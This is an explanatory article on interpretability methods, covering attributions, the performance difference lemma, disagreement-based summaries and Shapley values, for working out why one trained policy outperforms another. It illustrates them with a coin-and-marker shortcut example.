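# Comparing What Two Trained Policies Rely On to Explain Why One Performs Better

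## Policies, performance gaps and attributions

In machine learning, a policy is a function, today usually a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. A program that plays a video game from the pixels on the screen has a policy, and so does the controller of a walking robot. A language model is also a policy, because at each step it takes in the text so far and chooses the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Two policies trained for the same task can earn the same score in training and then perform very differently on new inputs. One way to find out why is to compare which parts of the image, words in the prompt, or signals inside the network each policy uses. This comparison might explain the difference in performance after the fact, or even forecast it before anyone runs the policies under new conditions.

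### Returns, gaps and shortcuts

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its policy to collect more. In the standard formalism, as Saulières (2026) lays it out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a state is a set of features. A deterministic policy names one action for each state, and a stochastic policy gives every action a probability. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Developers often discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1, so the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is

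$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the average runs over whatever is random in the environment and in the policy.

The performance gap between policies A and B is the difference between their average returns on the same set of situations $D$, written $V_D(A)-V_D(B)$. For classifiers, the gap is the difference in accuracy. The set has to be stated because two policies can perform equally well on one set and very differently on another. Situations are in-distribution if they are drawn in the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution if they differ from it systematically, such as photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds or game levels with a new layout.

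Two runs of the same training code rarely give the same policy. Each run starts from random weights and processes the data in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes those random choices. A different seed produces a different network, though its behaviour is sometimes the same.

When two policies perform differently only out of distribution, the cause is often a shortcut, a cue that predicts success in training but not once conditions change. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify mostly by texture, so they may label a hairless cat with wrinkled skin an elephant. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) examines when this happens, using artificial datasets that separately vary how reliably a feature indicates the right label and how easily a network can extract it from the input. ResNet-18, a standard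 image network, learned to rely more on the colour of a large circle than on the colour of a small square, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. A network can therefore learn a shortcut because it is easy to extract, even if the training data contains a more reliable cue.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists two definitions of "shortcut" besides the one above: a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that is brittle under adversarial changes to the input.

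### The coin and the marker

A small example shows most of the problem. In each one-step episode, a coin lies on the left or right, and a marker on the wall points left or right. The agent sees both and moves left or right, earning 1 if it reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. In training, the marker always points to the coin. Agent A goes to the coin, and agent B goes where the marker points. Both earn 1 in every training episode, and their behavior there is identical, so watching them in training can't distinguish them. When the marker points away from the coin, A still earns 1 but B earns 0, so the gap in average reward on any test set equals the fraction of episodes with a wrong marker.

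B's policy is optimal in every situation it met in training, so its training did not fail in the ordinary sense. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study larger versions of the same problem. In one, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that usually lies in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" (the proxy goal) mostly earns as much as "go to the cheese" (the true goal). They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one, and distinguishing otherwise. Their theorem concerns the usual training objective, which is to maximize average return, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the optimum, some policy that passes training will pursue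 the proxy goal in deployment. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't give its probability. In the coin example the share is zero, so B passes even if training must reach the exact optimum.

Telling A from B requires observations in which the coin and marker disagree. Li and colleagues use such conflicts to define a shortcut formally. They take pairs of inputs that match in one feature and differ in the other, and compare the model's errors on the two kinds of pair. Hermann and colleagues use a measure that is easy to apply here. They run a model over a grid of combinations of the two features, and subtract its agreement with a rule that uses only the core feature (the coin) from its agreement with a rule that uses only the shortcut (the marker). The score runs from −1 to 1, with A at one end and B at the other. Both methods measure reliance, which is how much a policy's behaviour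 changes when a feature of the situation changes.

### Families of attribution

When there are only two cues, a researcher can flip each in turn to test whether a policy relies on it. But an image has many thousands of pixels and a large network has billions of weights, so in practice researchers estimate reliance with attributions, which are scores for how much an input feature or an internal component contributed to an output. A heat map of the scores for every pixel is called a saliency map. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods for inputs and methods for internals developed in separate research communities but share most of their techniques.

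The scores that take the least compute come from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input value changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives it for every pixel. It describes only the effect of tiny changes, not of larger ones such as a marker swinging from left to right. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline input to the actual one.

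Perturbation methods change part of the input and record how the output changes. Occlusion, an early example, covers one patch of an image at a time with a grey square. This comes close to the definition of reliance, but it requires running the network once for every patch, and the result depends on what covers the patch. Neither A nor B was trained on images of a wall with a grey square in place of the marker.

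Removing features one at a time also misses cues that work together or substitute for one another. Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, address this by averaging what a feature adds to each subset of the other features. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so tools such as SHAP approximate the average.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. In its simplest form the rule is

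$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ is the relevance that $j$ has to hand out. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what bias terms and small stabilizing constants absorb. As *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains, transformers (the architecture behind most language models) break this conservation, partly because their attention weights themselves depend on the input. Some of the newer versions therefore hold those weights fixed during the backward pass.

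Attention weights can themselves serve as scores. A transformer's attention head computes, for each position in the input, a weighted average of information from other positions. The weights sum to one, and the network computes them anyway, so reading them takes almost no extra work.

Researchers can also attribute a network's output to its internal components. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on one input, runs it on an altered input, and then repeats the altered run with one activation restored to its original value. The more this restores the original output, the more that component matters. Attribution patching estimates the same effect from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass. The components may be neurons, attention heads, whole layers, or units that a second network has learned from the activations. Crosscoders, which researchers use to compare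 two language models, learn units of this last kind.

### Attending and depending

A policy attends to a feature when the feature has a large attention weight or saliency score, and depends on the feature when the policy's behaviour changes as the feature changes. Attention and dependence often occur together, but not reliably.

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small transformers to sort elliptic curves, a family of cubic equations, into two classes from a list of 128 numbers per curve. In the network Konda examined most closely, positions 11 and 13 in the list received the most attention. In one head, position 11 had a weight of 0.101, while position 31 had less than 0.01. Konda then copied the activations at each position from a curve of one class into the run on a curve of the other class, and averaged the effect over 200 pairs. Position 31 had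 the largest effect, recovering 3.4% of the difference between the two outputs, while position 11 was not in the top ten. The attention weights correctly indicated that prime-numbered positions matter most, but misidentified which of those positions matter most.

A position's attention weight doesn't always reflect how much it influences the output. A head multiplies each position's weight by a vector of information, so a heavily weighted position adds very little if its vector is close to zero. Information from a position with almost no direct attention can also reach the output through other positions.

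The mismatch can be enormous in large language models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to a meaningless marker at the start of the text. They argue that this lets an attention head do almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add. Yet removing the first tokens can make a model's predictions much worse. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, had Llama-2-13B process a long book while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 5158. When they gave four of those places to the first four tokens of the text, perplexity fell to 5.40. With four line breaks there instead, it was 5.60. The model depends heavily on having something in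 those places, but hardly at all on what it is. A claim that a policy depends on a feature is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how the feature was changed, because deleting it and replacing it can give opposite answers.

This matters for comparisons because the first token's share of attention varies between models. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, cite an earlier result in which a small change to the architecture cut that share from 46.7% to 4.8%, although they did not see the effect in their own, far smaller models. Two models that differ in this respect will have very different attention maps even if they use the text in the same way.

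A method can also be accurate for one policy and inaccurate for the other. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) say that a token influences a language model if removing it would substantially change what the model writes. By that standard, the common method of averaging attention weights over all heads works acceptably for some models and badly for others, including Phi-3.5-mini. For a comparison, this is arguably worse than noise that affects both policies equally, because the apparent difference between the policies may come entirely from the method. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got much better scores by learning how much weight to give each head from the effects of actually removing tokens.

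### Three claims of rising strength

Suppose that A's attributions favour the coin and B's favour the marker. The modest claim is that the two policies' attributions differ. To support it, the comparison must use the same method and the same situations for both policies, and the difference must be larger than the one between policies trained identically except for the seed. The seed condition matters because networks can differ greatly in attention while behaving almost identically, at least in-distribution. Konda trained fifty networks that differed only in their seeds. The ratio of attention on prime positions to attention on the rest, averaged over the first layer's heads, ranged from 2.1 to 50 across the networks. Yet every pair of networks gave the same answer on more than 98.8% of the test curves.

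A stronger claim is that the difference in attributions predicts which policy will fail. A single pair of policies cannot support this claim, because if one fails, every difference between them coincides with the failure. Supporting it requires measuring attributions for many policies, then measuring their performance in situations that were not used to choose the attribution method. Even then, a difference that predicts failure may not cause it. If undertrained agents both put more saliency on the marker and steer badly, saliency will predict failure even if none of them uses the marker. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits Shmueli (2010) with describing this gap between predictive and explanatory modelling.

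The strongest claim is that the difference in reliance causes the policy to fail. On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation, a causal claim is a claim about what would happen under an intervention. Testing the claim therefore requires changing the reliance, leaving the rest of the policy alone, and measuring the failures again. A researcher could blank the marker signal inside B. If B then guessed at random, it would reach the coin in half of the episodes with a wrong marker, up from none, which would show that the marker signal had caused the failures. B would also start to lose half of the episodes with a correct marker, because the coin itself does not affect B's actions.

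Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place interpretability claims on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The bottom rung is associations, the next is effects of interventions, and the top is counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether B would have reached the coin in this episode if its marker signal had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the rung above. A link between attributions and failures across many policies is still an association, even if each attribution came from an intervention such as occlusion. A successful intervention also does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism, since other pathways in the network may produce the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers against the evidence for each,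 and about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than the findings, because verbs like "encodes" and "mediates" can suggest a cause when the experiment measured a correlation.

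## Finding the situations in which two policies part

Before looking inside two policies, a researcher can find out where they behave differently and how much each difference affects performance. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents, draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton's account of contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. A good answer must cite a difference between the two cases. Oxygen helps explain why a building burned, but not why it burned while its neighbours, which also had oxygen, didn't. Likewise, a cue that both policies use in the same way can't explain why one does better, so it makes sense to look for differences first.

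### The performance difference lemma

The basic tool is an identity called the performance difference lemma. Researchers usually credit it to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), though *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also cites Howard (1960).

Let $V^B(s)$ be the return that policy B can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^B(s,a)$ the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows B. The advantage of $a$ is the difference, $\mathrm{Adv}^B(s,a)=Q^B(s,a)-V^B(s)$. It measures how much better or worse $a$ is than B's usual behaviour in that state, provided B makes every later decision. In the standard form, which Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves step by step, the lemma is

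$$V(A)-V(B)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{A}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\mathrm{Adv}^{B}(s,a)\right].$$

Here $d^A(s)$ is the share of time A spends in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ converts the average per step into a total for the episode. The gap in return therefore equals B's advantages for A's actions, averaged over the states A visits and multiplied by this factor. The identity is exact for any two policies in the same environment.

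The proof is easiest to picture as a series of handovers from A to B. If A takes the first action and B takes the rest, the return differs from B's by the advantage of A's first action. If A takes the first two actions, the return changes again by the discounted advantage of the second. Delaying the handover by another step adds another such term each time, until A plays the whole episode.

If A and B are deterministic and choose the same action in a state, that state adds zero to the performance gap, because B's own action has no advantage over itself. Only disagreement states, where the two policies choose different actions, can contribute to the gap. For stochastic policies, disagreement states are those where the action probabilities differ. A disagreement can also have no effect on performance, as when two routes to the goal are equally long.

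Suppose the marker in the coin example is wrong in 20% of episodes. Agent A, which goes to the coin, has a return of 1, and agent B, which follows the marker, has a return of 0.8. An episode lasts one step, so there is no discounting and the factor in front drops out. In the 80% of episodes with a correct marker, the agents move the same way and the advantage of A's action is 0. In the other 20%, moving to the coin would earn 1 and B earns 0, so the advantage is 1. The average is $0.8\times 0+0.2\times 1=0.2$, which equals the whole gap in return, and all of it comes from disagreement states. This calculation divides the gap among situations, and a separate one is needed to divide it among input features such as the coin and the marker.

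In longer tasks, a few disagreements may account for most of the difference in performance. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) gives the example of financial trading. Most of the time prices barely move, so buying or not buying makes little difference to profit. Most of the available profit depends on acting correctly at the few moments when the price jumps. A single disagreement at one of these moments can therefore affect profit more than many disagreements during the rest of the day.

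### Collecting and ranking disagreements

A video game has too many states to check each one for disagreement between two agents, so *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) introduces an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that collects disagreements during play. One agent, the Leader, plays the game. At each state, the algorithm also computes the action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take. If the actions differ, it saves the state and lets the Disagreer play on alone for a few steps (five in the Frogger experiments). Then it returns the Disagreer to the Leader's path and continues to the next disagreement.

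The algorithm next rates how much each disagreement matters. One option is to ask how strongly each agent's Q-values favour its own action over the other's. But two agents may each rate the other's choice as poor and still end up in the same place, as when one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right. Amitai and Amir's user studies therefore used the states that the two agents reach after the split. Each agent's value function scores both end states, after rescaling, because the raw values of different agents need not be on the same scale. The importance of the disagreement is

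$$\left|\left[V^L(s_L)+V^D(s_L)\right]-\left[V^L(s_D)+V^D(s_D)\right]\right|,$$

where $s_L$ and $s_D$ are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach. It is large when both agents' value functions favour the same end state by a wide margin.

Finally, the algorithm picks the five highest-ranked disagreements and makes a video clip of each, with the disagreement in the middle. It skips clips that begin or end in the same state as one already chosen, clips that overlap too much, and cases where the two agents' paths rejoin just before the end.

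Amitai and Amir tested the clips on 74 people recruited online. Participants watched agents play Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and a river, and picked the better player in each of three pairs. An expert agent averaged 110,000 points, an agent with poor perception of oncoming cars 55,000, and an agent with half the training 50,000. One group saw DISAGREEMENTS clips, with each agent taking a turn as Leader. The other saw clips from HIGHLIGHTS, an earlier method that summarizes each agent separately, using the states where its best action beats its second-best by the widest margin. The DISAGREEMENTS group did significantly better on all three pairs, though the evidence was weakest for the pair without the expert (p = 0.018). Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group called the expert indecisive, probably because one clip showed it hopping between logs.

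A second study had 45 participants watch cars on a simulated highway and judge which of two agents showed more of some trait, such as keeping its distance. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS in only one comparison, and that was mostly luck, because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent showed it only in the bottom lane. DISAGREEMENTS clips seem to help people pick the better agent, but there is much less evidence that they help people describe how two agents differ.

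The ranking also leaves out how often a disagreement occurs, which the lemma includes. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison* (Lee, 2022) shows how much this can matter in a small grid with a goal worth +1, a lava square worth −1, and moves that sometimes slip sideways. Lee compared a careful, optimal policy with one that takes the shortest path. The state with the largest difference in Q-values was next to the lava. Lee's own measure follows the careful policy from the start until it first reaches a given state, then compares the return from continuing with the return from switching to the other policy. By that measure, the most important state was next to the start, where switching lowers the return by 0.029. The careful policy rarely reaches the square by the lava, so a bad decision there reduces the average return only slightly. Lee's calculation needs a finite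 set of states and known transition probabilities, which rules out most video games, but counting how often each kind of disagreement occurs is easy in any simulator.

### When a contrast helps people

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, gave people a different task and got a different result. Participants used a decision tree to predict an agent's next move in a 20-by-20 maze. A complete tree showed the agent's action for every situation. A contrastive tree showed the action only where it differed from that of a simple policy participants had memorized, and otherwise indicated that the agent did the same as that policy. Small trees had four or five leaves and large ones nine or ten, and each participant saw all four combinations of sizes.

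The contrastive trees were never significantly better, even when they were small and the complete trees were large. People answered faster with complete trees whenever the contrastive tree was large, and rated complete trees as easier whenever the complete tree was small. Accuracy did not differ significantly. The researchers excluded 36 of 87 people for failing the practice questions, so the result applies to people who can read such trees fairly comfortably.

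These findings are compatible with Amitai and Amir's. Participants in the Frogger study had to choose between two agents, so a display of the differences was close to the answer they needed. In the maze study, participants were asked about one agent, and the contrast gave them a second policy to keep in mind. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the studies also differ in format, with videos in one and trees in the other. If it is right, contrastive methods would be better for explaining why A outperforms B, and complete descriptions would be better for predicting what A will do next.

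### Ability and preference

Two agents may part because one is worse at the task or because their designers rewarded different things. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate these cases. They collect disagreements as Amitai and Amir do, let each agent continue alone for up to ten steps, and count a disagreement as a matter of preference if it meets three conditions:

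- Both agents strongly favour their own action. The method passes each agent's Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. The largest of these numbers, averaged over the two agents, must exceed 0.8.
- The agents value the disagreement state almost equally, with a difference below 0.1 after rescaling values to run from 0 to 1.
- Each agent values the state it reaches about as highly as the other agent values its own, again within 0.1.

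Gajcin and colleagues trained agents to merge a simulated car into a lane that already held another car. A cautious reference agent slowed down and merged behind it. They trained further agents with increasingly large rewards for progress. At the lowest reward weight they report, the agent also merged behind, and none of its 1,490 disagreements with the reference agent counted as a preference. At the three higher weights, the agents merged in front, and 182 of 2,779, 216 of 2,464 and 927 of 2,756 disagreements counted as preferences.

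In the comparison pairs, both agents had the same reward and the same amount of training. These pairs had between 1,843 and 2,910 disagreements, as many as the pairs with different rewards, but none of these disagreements met all three conditions. A raw count of disagreements is therefore almost useless for telling whether two policies differ in an interesting way. Pairs in which one agent had a tenth as much training as the other also produced no preference disagreements.

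That last comparison is an easy test of whether the method can detect a difference in ability. The undertrained agent had learned no meaningful strategy, so its Q-values may not have favoured any action strongly enough. A harder test is an agent whose Q-values strongly favour the wrong action. Suppose the corridor in the coin example is so long that reaching either end takes more than ten steps, and that B's value estimates, like its actions, depend on the marker. When the marker is wrong, both agents can strongly favour their own direction. Both value the starting state highly, because each always earned 1 from there in training, and ten steps later both still value their position highly. All three conditions hold, so the method classifies the disagreement as a difference of preference, although A will earn 1 and B will earn 0.

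The conditions fail here because they rely on each agent's own estimates, which a shortcut can corrupt along with the policy. The method then misclassifies the failures that a comparison of reliance should explain. A better test would run both agents to the end of the episode and score both outcomes under both reward functions. The difference looks like preference if each agent does better by its own reward, and like ability if one agent does better by both.

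The first condition also depends on the scale of the rewards. If two actions have Q-values that differ by 1, the softmax assigns the better one a probability of 0.73, which is below the threshold. Multiplying every reward by ten raises that probability above 0.99, though the best policy is still the same. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of thresholds and hope to learn them automatically.

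### Whose states to compare on

Two image classifiers can easily be tested on the same pictures because their answers don't affect which picture comes next. But a game-playing agent's actions affect what it sees later, and the words a language model has already written become part of its input. A comparison of such policies therefore has to specify which policy's states it uses.

The lemma above combines A's states with B's values. *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization* (2024) gives a second version that combines B's states with A's values. Both give the same total gap, but they can place it in different states. Suppose a door has two levers behind it, and the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives none. A goes through the door and pulls the left lever. B stays outside and gets no reward, but would pull the right lever if it went in. In the first version, the door contributes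 0, because going in is worthless if B then takes over, and the levers contribute 1. In the second, the door contributes 1, and the levers contribute 0 because B never reaches them. The total gap is exact, but its location depends on the version, so it isn't quite right to speak of *the* situation that causes it.

Using B's states with B's values gives 0 in this example, which is wrong. Kakade and Langford call this problem a measure mismatch, in which a policy's advantages can look small on the states it visits and be large on the states a better policy would visit. Dispoto and colleagues handle it by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of the largest difference between the policies. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the penalty's multiplier in their simplest bound is about 495,000, while no return can exceed 100. The bound is therefore uninformative for two deterministic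 policies that disagree in even one state, although Dispoto and colleagues use its two parts as a training objective.

The choice matters even more for attributions. If each agent's attributions come from its own episodes, the averages may differ only because the agents saw different things. Even for a single network, enemies would account for a larger share of the attributions in levels full of enemies than in empty ones.

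Running both networks on A's states removes that problem but may put B in situations it never meets in its own play. Lee tested agents for the Atari game Amidar in such states, including some that normal play can't reach. The agents overestimated the value of these states and sometimes hardly moved. They did worst where their internal activations were far from those in ordinary play. B's attributions on A's states might therefore show how B fails in unfamiliar situations and explain little of the behaviour behind its usual score. B's Q-values may be just as unreliable there, so it's safer to estimate the advantages in the lemma by restarting the simulator in those states and letting B play on.

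A reasonable compromise is to draw half the states from each agent's episodes, run both networks on all of them, and report the two halves separately. If B's attributions give the marker more weight than A's do in both halves, unfamiliar states probably don't explain the difference. If the difference appears only on A's states, it may arise because those states are unfamiliar to B.

### What agreement leaves open

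A disagreement shows where two policies differ, but not which cue causes the difference. If every wrong marker in a test were also red, B's failures could mean that it follows markers or that it moves away from the coin whenever it sees red. Telling these explanations apart requires episodes in which the marker's colour and direction vary independently.

Agreement is even less informative, because agents that rely on different cues can still act identically. When every marker is correct, A and B use different cues but never disagree, so DISAGREEMENTS has no clips to show and the lemma correctly gives a gap of zero. If a researcher runs 1,000 random episodes of this kind and finds no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the agents disagree in fewer than about 0.3% of such episodes. A longer test without disagreement would lower that figure, but it would still apply only to episodes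 drawn in the same way.

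## Dividing a gap in return among input features

The Shapley value is the usual tool for dividing a gap in return among features rather than situations. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to share the proceeds of a joint effort.

### The Shapley formula

Let $F$ be a set of $n$ players, and let $v(C)$ be the payoff that a group $C$ of them earns without the others. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

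$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the amount $i$ adds by joining $C$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $C$ arrive before $i$ when all the players arrive in random order. A player's Shapley value is therefore what the player adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order. With two players there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

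$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\emptyset)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party has a majority alone, but any two have one together, so each party's Shapley value is 1/3.

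Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions. A player who never adds anything gets zero, and two players who always add the same amount get the same value. If a new game is a weighted sum of two others, its values are the same weighted sum of theirs. The condition that matters most for a performance gap is efficiency, which requires the values to add up to the whole payoff:

$$\sum_{i\in F}\phi_i(v)=v(F)-v(\emptyset).$$

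### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

In machine learning, the players are input features, and $v(C)$ describes what a model does when it has only the features in $C$. For an agent, this could mean several things. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek began a framework called SVERL to distinguish them in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), and their 2025 paper extends it to three targets. For behaviour, $v(C)$ is the probability that the agent takes a given action. For outcomes, it is the return the agent actually receives from state $s$ if it has only the features in $C$ whenever it is in $s$ and all the features in every other state. For predictions, it is an estimate of that return by the agent's value function or an outside observer.

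A feature can get very different credit for an agent's behaviour, its return and its predicted return. Suppose a self-driving car turns right at a junction because a road sign points right, but the road to the left is just as short. The sign gets credit for the car's behaviour but none for its return. A feature can also get positive credit for one quantity and negative credit for another. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, an agent guesses AA and learns that one of the two letters is correct. This clue gets positive credit for the next guess and for the return, because the agent plays better with it. It gets negative credit for the predicted return, because it leaves two possible codes, while a clue of zero would have left only one.

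Several earlier papers applied SHAP to an agent's value function to explain the agent. Beechey and colleagues use a four-square grid to show why this doesn't explain performance. The agent loses 1 point per move, gains 10 at the goal, and does best by going north from every square. It collects 8 from either square in the bottom row and 9 from either square in the row above. An observer who doesn't know where the agent is would predict the average, 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8, so SHAP assigns the vertical coordinate a credit of −0.5. But the agent would go north and collect 8 even without its coordinates, so the vertical coordinate contributes nothing to its performance.

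Credits based on the value function can also miss features that affect the result. An optimal noughts-and-crosses player always draws against a perfect opponent, so its value function is zero on every board and every square gets zero credit. In one position, the player must block a line or lose, so the two squares that reveal the threat matter to the result. Beechey and colleagues find that these two squares get the most credit when the payoff is the outcome. The value function misses their effect because it is always calculated as if the agent will have every feature when it acts. Comparing two policies' returns therefore requires credits based on the outcome.

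### The gap as a sum over features

When the payoff is the outcome, $v(F)$ is the return $V^{\pi}(s)$ that policy $\pi$ normally collects from $s$. Write $N^{\pi}(s)$ for $v(\emptyset)$, the return it collects with no information about $s$. Efficiency then says that $V^{\pi}(s)$ equals $N^{\pi}(s)$ plus the sum of the credits. Subtracting this equation for B from the one for A gives

$$V^A(s)-V^B(s)=\bigl[N^A(s)-N^B(s)\bigr]+\sum_{i\in F}\bigl[\phi_i^A(s)-\phi_i^B(s)\bigr].$$

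The gap in return at a state equals the difference between the two policies' no-information returns, plus the sum of the differences in credit for each feature. This holds exactly for any two policies with the same features.

In the coin example, suppose the coin is on the right and the marker points right in a training episode. Whenever an agent lacks a feature, the calculation replaces it with a random value from the training episodes, drawn independently of the other feature. With no information, each agent goes right half of the time and earns 0.5. Agent A earns 1 whenever it has the coin's position, with or without the marker, so the coin's credit is $\tfrac12(1-0.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0.5$ and the marker's is 0. For B, the coin's credit is 0 and the marker's is 0.5. The gap is $0+(0.5-0)+(0-0.5)=0$. The agents act identically in such episodes, even though all of A's credit goes to the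 coin and all of B's goes to the marker.

Now let the marker point left while the coin stays on the right. A's credits are still 0.5 for the coin and 0 for the marker. B's return falls from 0.5 without the marker to 0 with it, so B's credits are 0 for the coin and −0.5 for the marker. The gap is $0+(0.5-0)+(0-(-0.5))=1$. Half comes from A's use of the coin and half from B's use of the marker.

Averaging the credits over many episodes changes the result again. If the marker is wrong 20% of the time, B's average credit for it is $0.8\times0.5-0.2\times0.5=0.3$. The average gap of 0.2 then consists of +0.5 for the coin and −0.3 for the marker. Although the marker causes all of B's failures, it helps B on average. B does worse than A because it gains less from the marker than A gains from the coin.

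The no-information returns cancel in these cases, but they can differ between agents. Consider a third agent that always goes right. When the coin is on the right and the marker points left, this agent earns 1 with or without information, so both of its credits are 0. Of its lead of 1 over B, 0.5 comes from the difference in no-information returns and 0.5 from B's marker credit. Comparing only the credits would miss the first half of the gap, which arises because always going right happens to suit this state.

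B's −0.5 means that B would do better in that state without the marker, but a negative credit may reflect only what a feature would do if others were missing. Beechey and colleagues describe a grid in which a feature gets a negative credit although it does an optimal agent no harm. In one square the best move is north, and the agent collects 7. It would collect 6.83 with neither coordinate, 7 with only the horizontal one, and 6.5 with only the vertical one, because seeing only the vertical coordinate makes a wrong move east more likely. The vertical coordinate's credit is therefore about −0.17, although the agent still collects 7 when it has both.

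For tasks with many steps, adding up the credits from different states doesn't give the gap in average return, because each calculation hides features in only one state. Beechey and colleagues also define a global version that hides features in every state. They average its credits over the states the agent visits, partly because averaging over starting states puts too much weight on the start of a very long task. For a performance gap, starting states are the right choice because an episode's return is the return from its starting state, so averaging the credits over starting states divides the gap exactly.

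### Filling in missing features

The numbers above depend on how the calculation fills in a missing feature. Beechey and colleagues mostly use conditional draws, which take the missing values only from states that match the known ones. In training, the coin's position determines the marker's direction and vice versa. With conditional draws, either feature alone is therefore enough for either agent to earn 1. Both agents get credits of 0.25 for the coin and 0.25 for the marker, so the credits no longer distinguish them.

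| State | Draws from training states | A's credits (coin, marker) | B's credits (coin, marker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin right, marker right | independent | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Coin right, marker right | conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Coin right, marker left | independent | 0.5, 0 | 0, −0.5 |
| Coin right, marker left | conditional | 0.75, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.75 |

When the marker is wrong, conditional draws give the agents credits that differ by 0.5 for each feature, as independent draws do. But the credits themselves are misleading about what the agents rely on. A gets −0.25 for the marker even though the marker never affects its actions. This happens because a marker on the left implies a coin on the left in the training states.

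Researchers disagree about which method is better. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent draws for almost all purposes because, they say, conditional draws confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional draws for risk management. Independent draws can produce combinations of values that never occur in the data, and the model's output for those combinations may give strongly correlated features implausibly large credits. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on whether the user wants to know about the model or about the data.

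The objection to independent draws is serious for agents. In Minesweeper, they can produce a board whose numbers contradict each other, and a network's behaviour on such a board may be unrelated to how it normally plays. Beechey and colleagues call the resulting changes in behaviour uninterpretable. They add that the main advantage of independent draws is that features the policy doesn't use get zero credit, but that this matters little for neural networks, which usually use every feature to some degree.

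Comparing reliance still requires something like independent draws. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests conditional draws for models with highly correlated inputs, but a shortcut is a problem because it correlates highly with the right cue in training. Independent draws break that correlation by creating episodes in which the marker points away from the coin, which are missing from training but possible in a test. The policy's behaviour in these invented states matters to a researcher if the states could occur in deployment, and is otherwise mostly noise.

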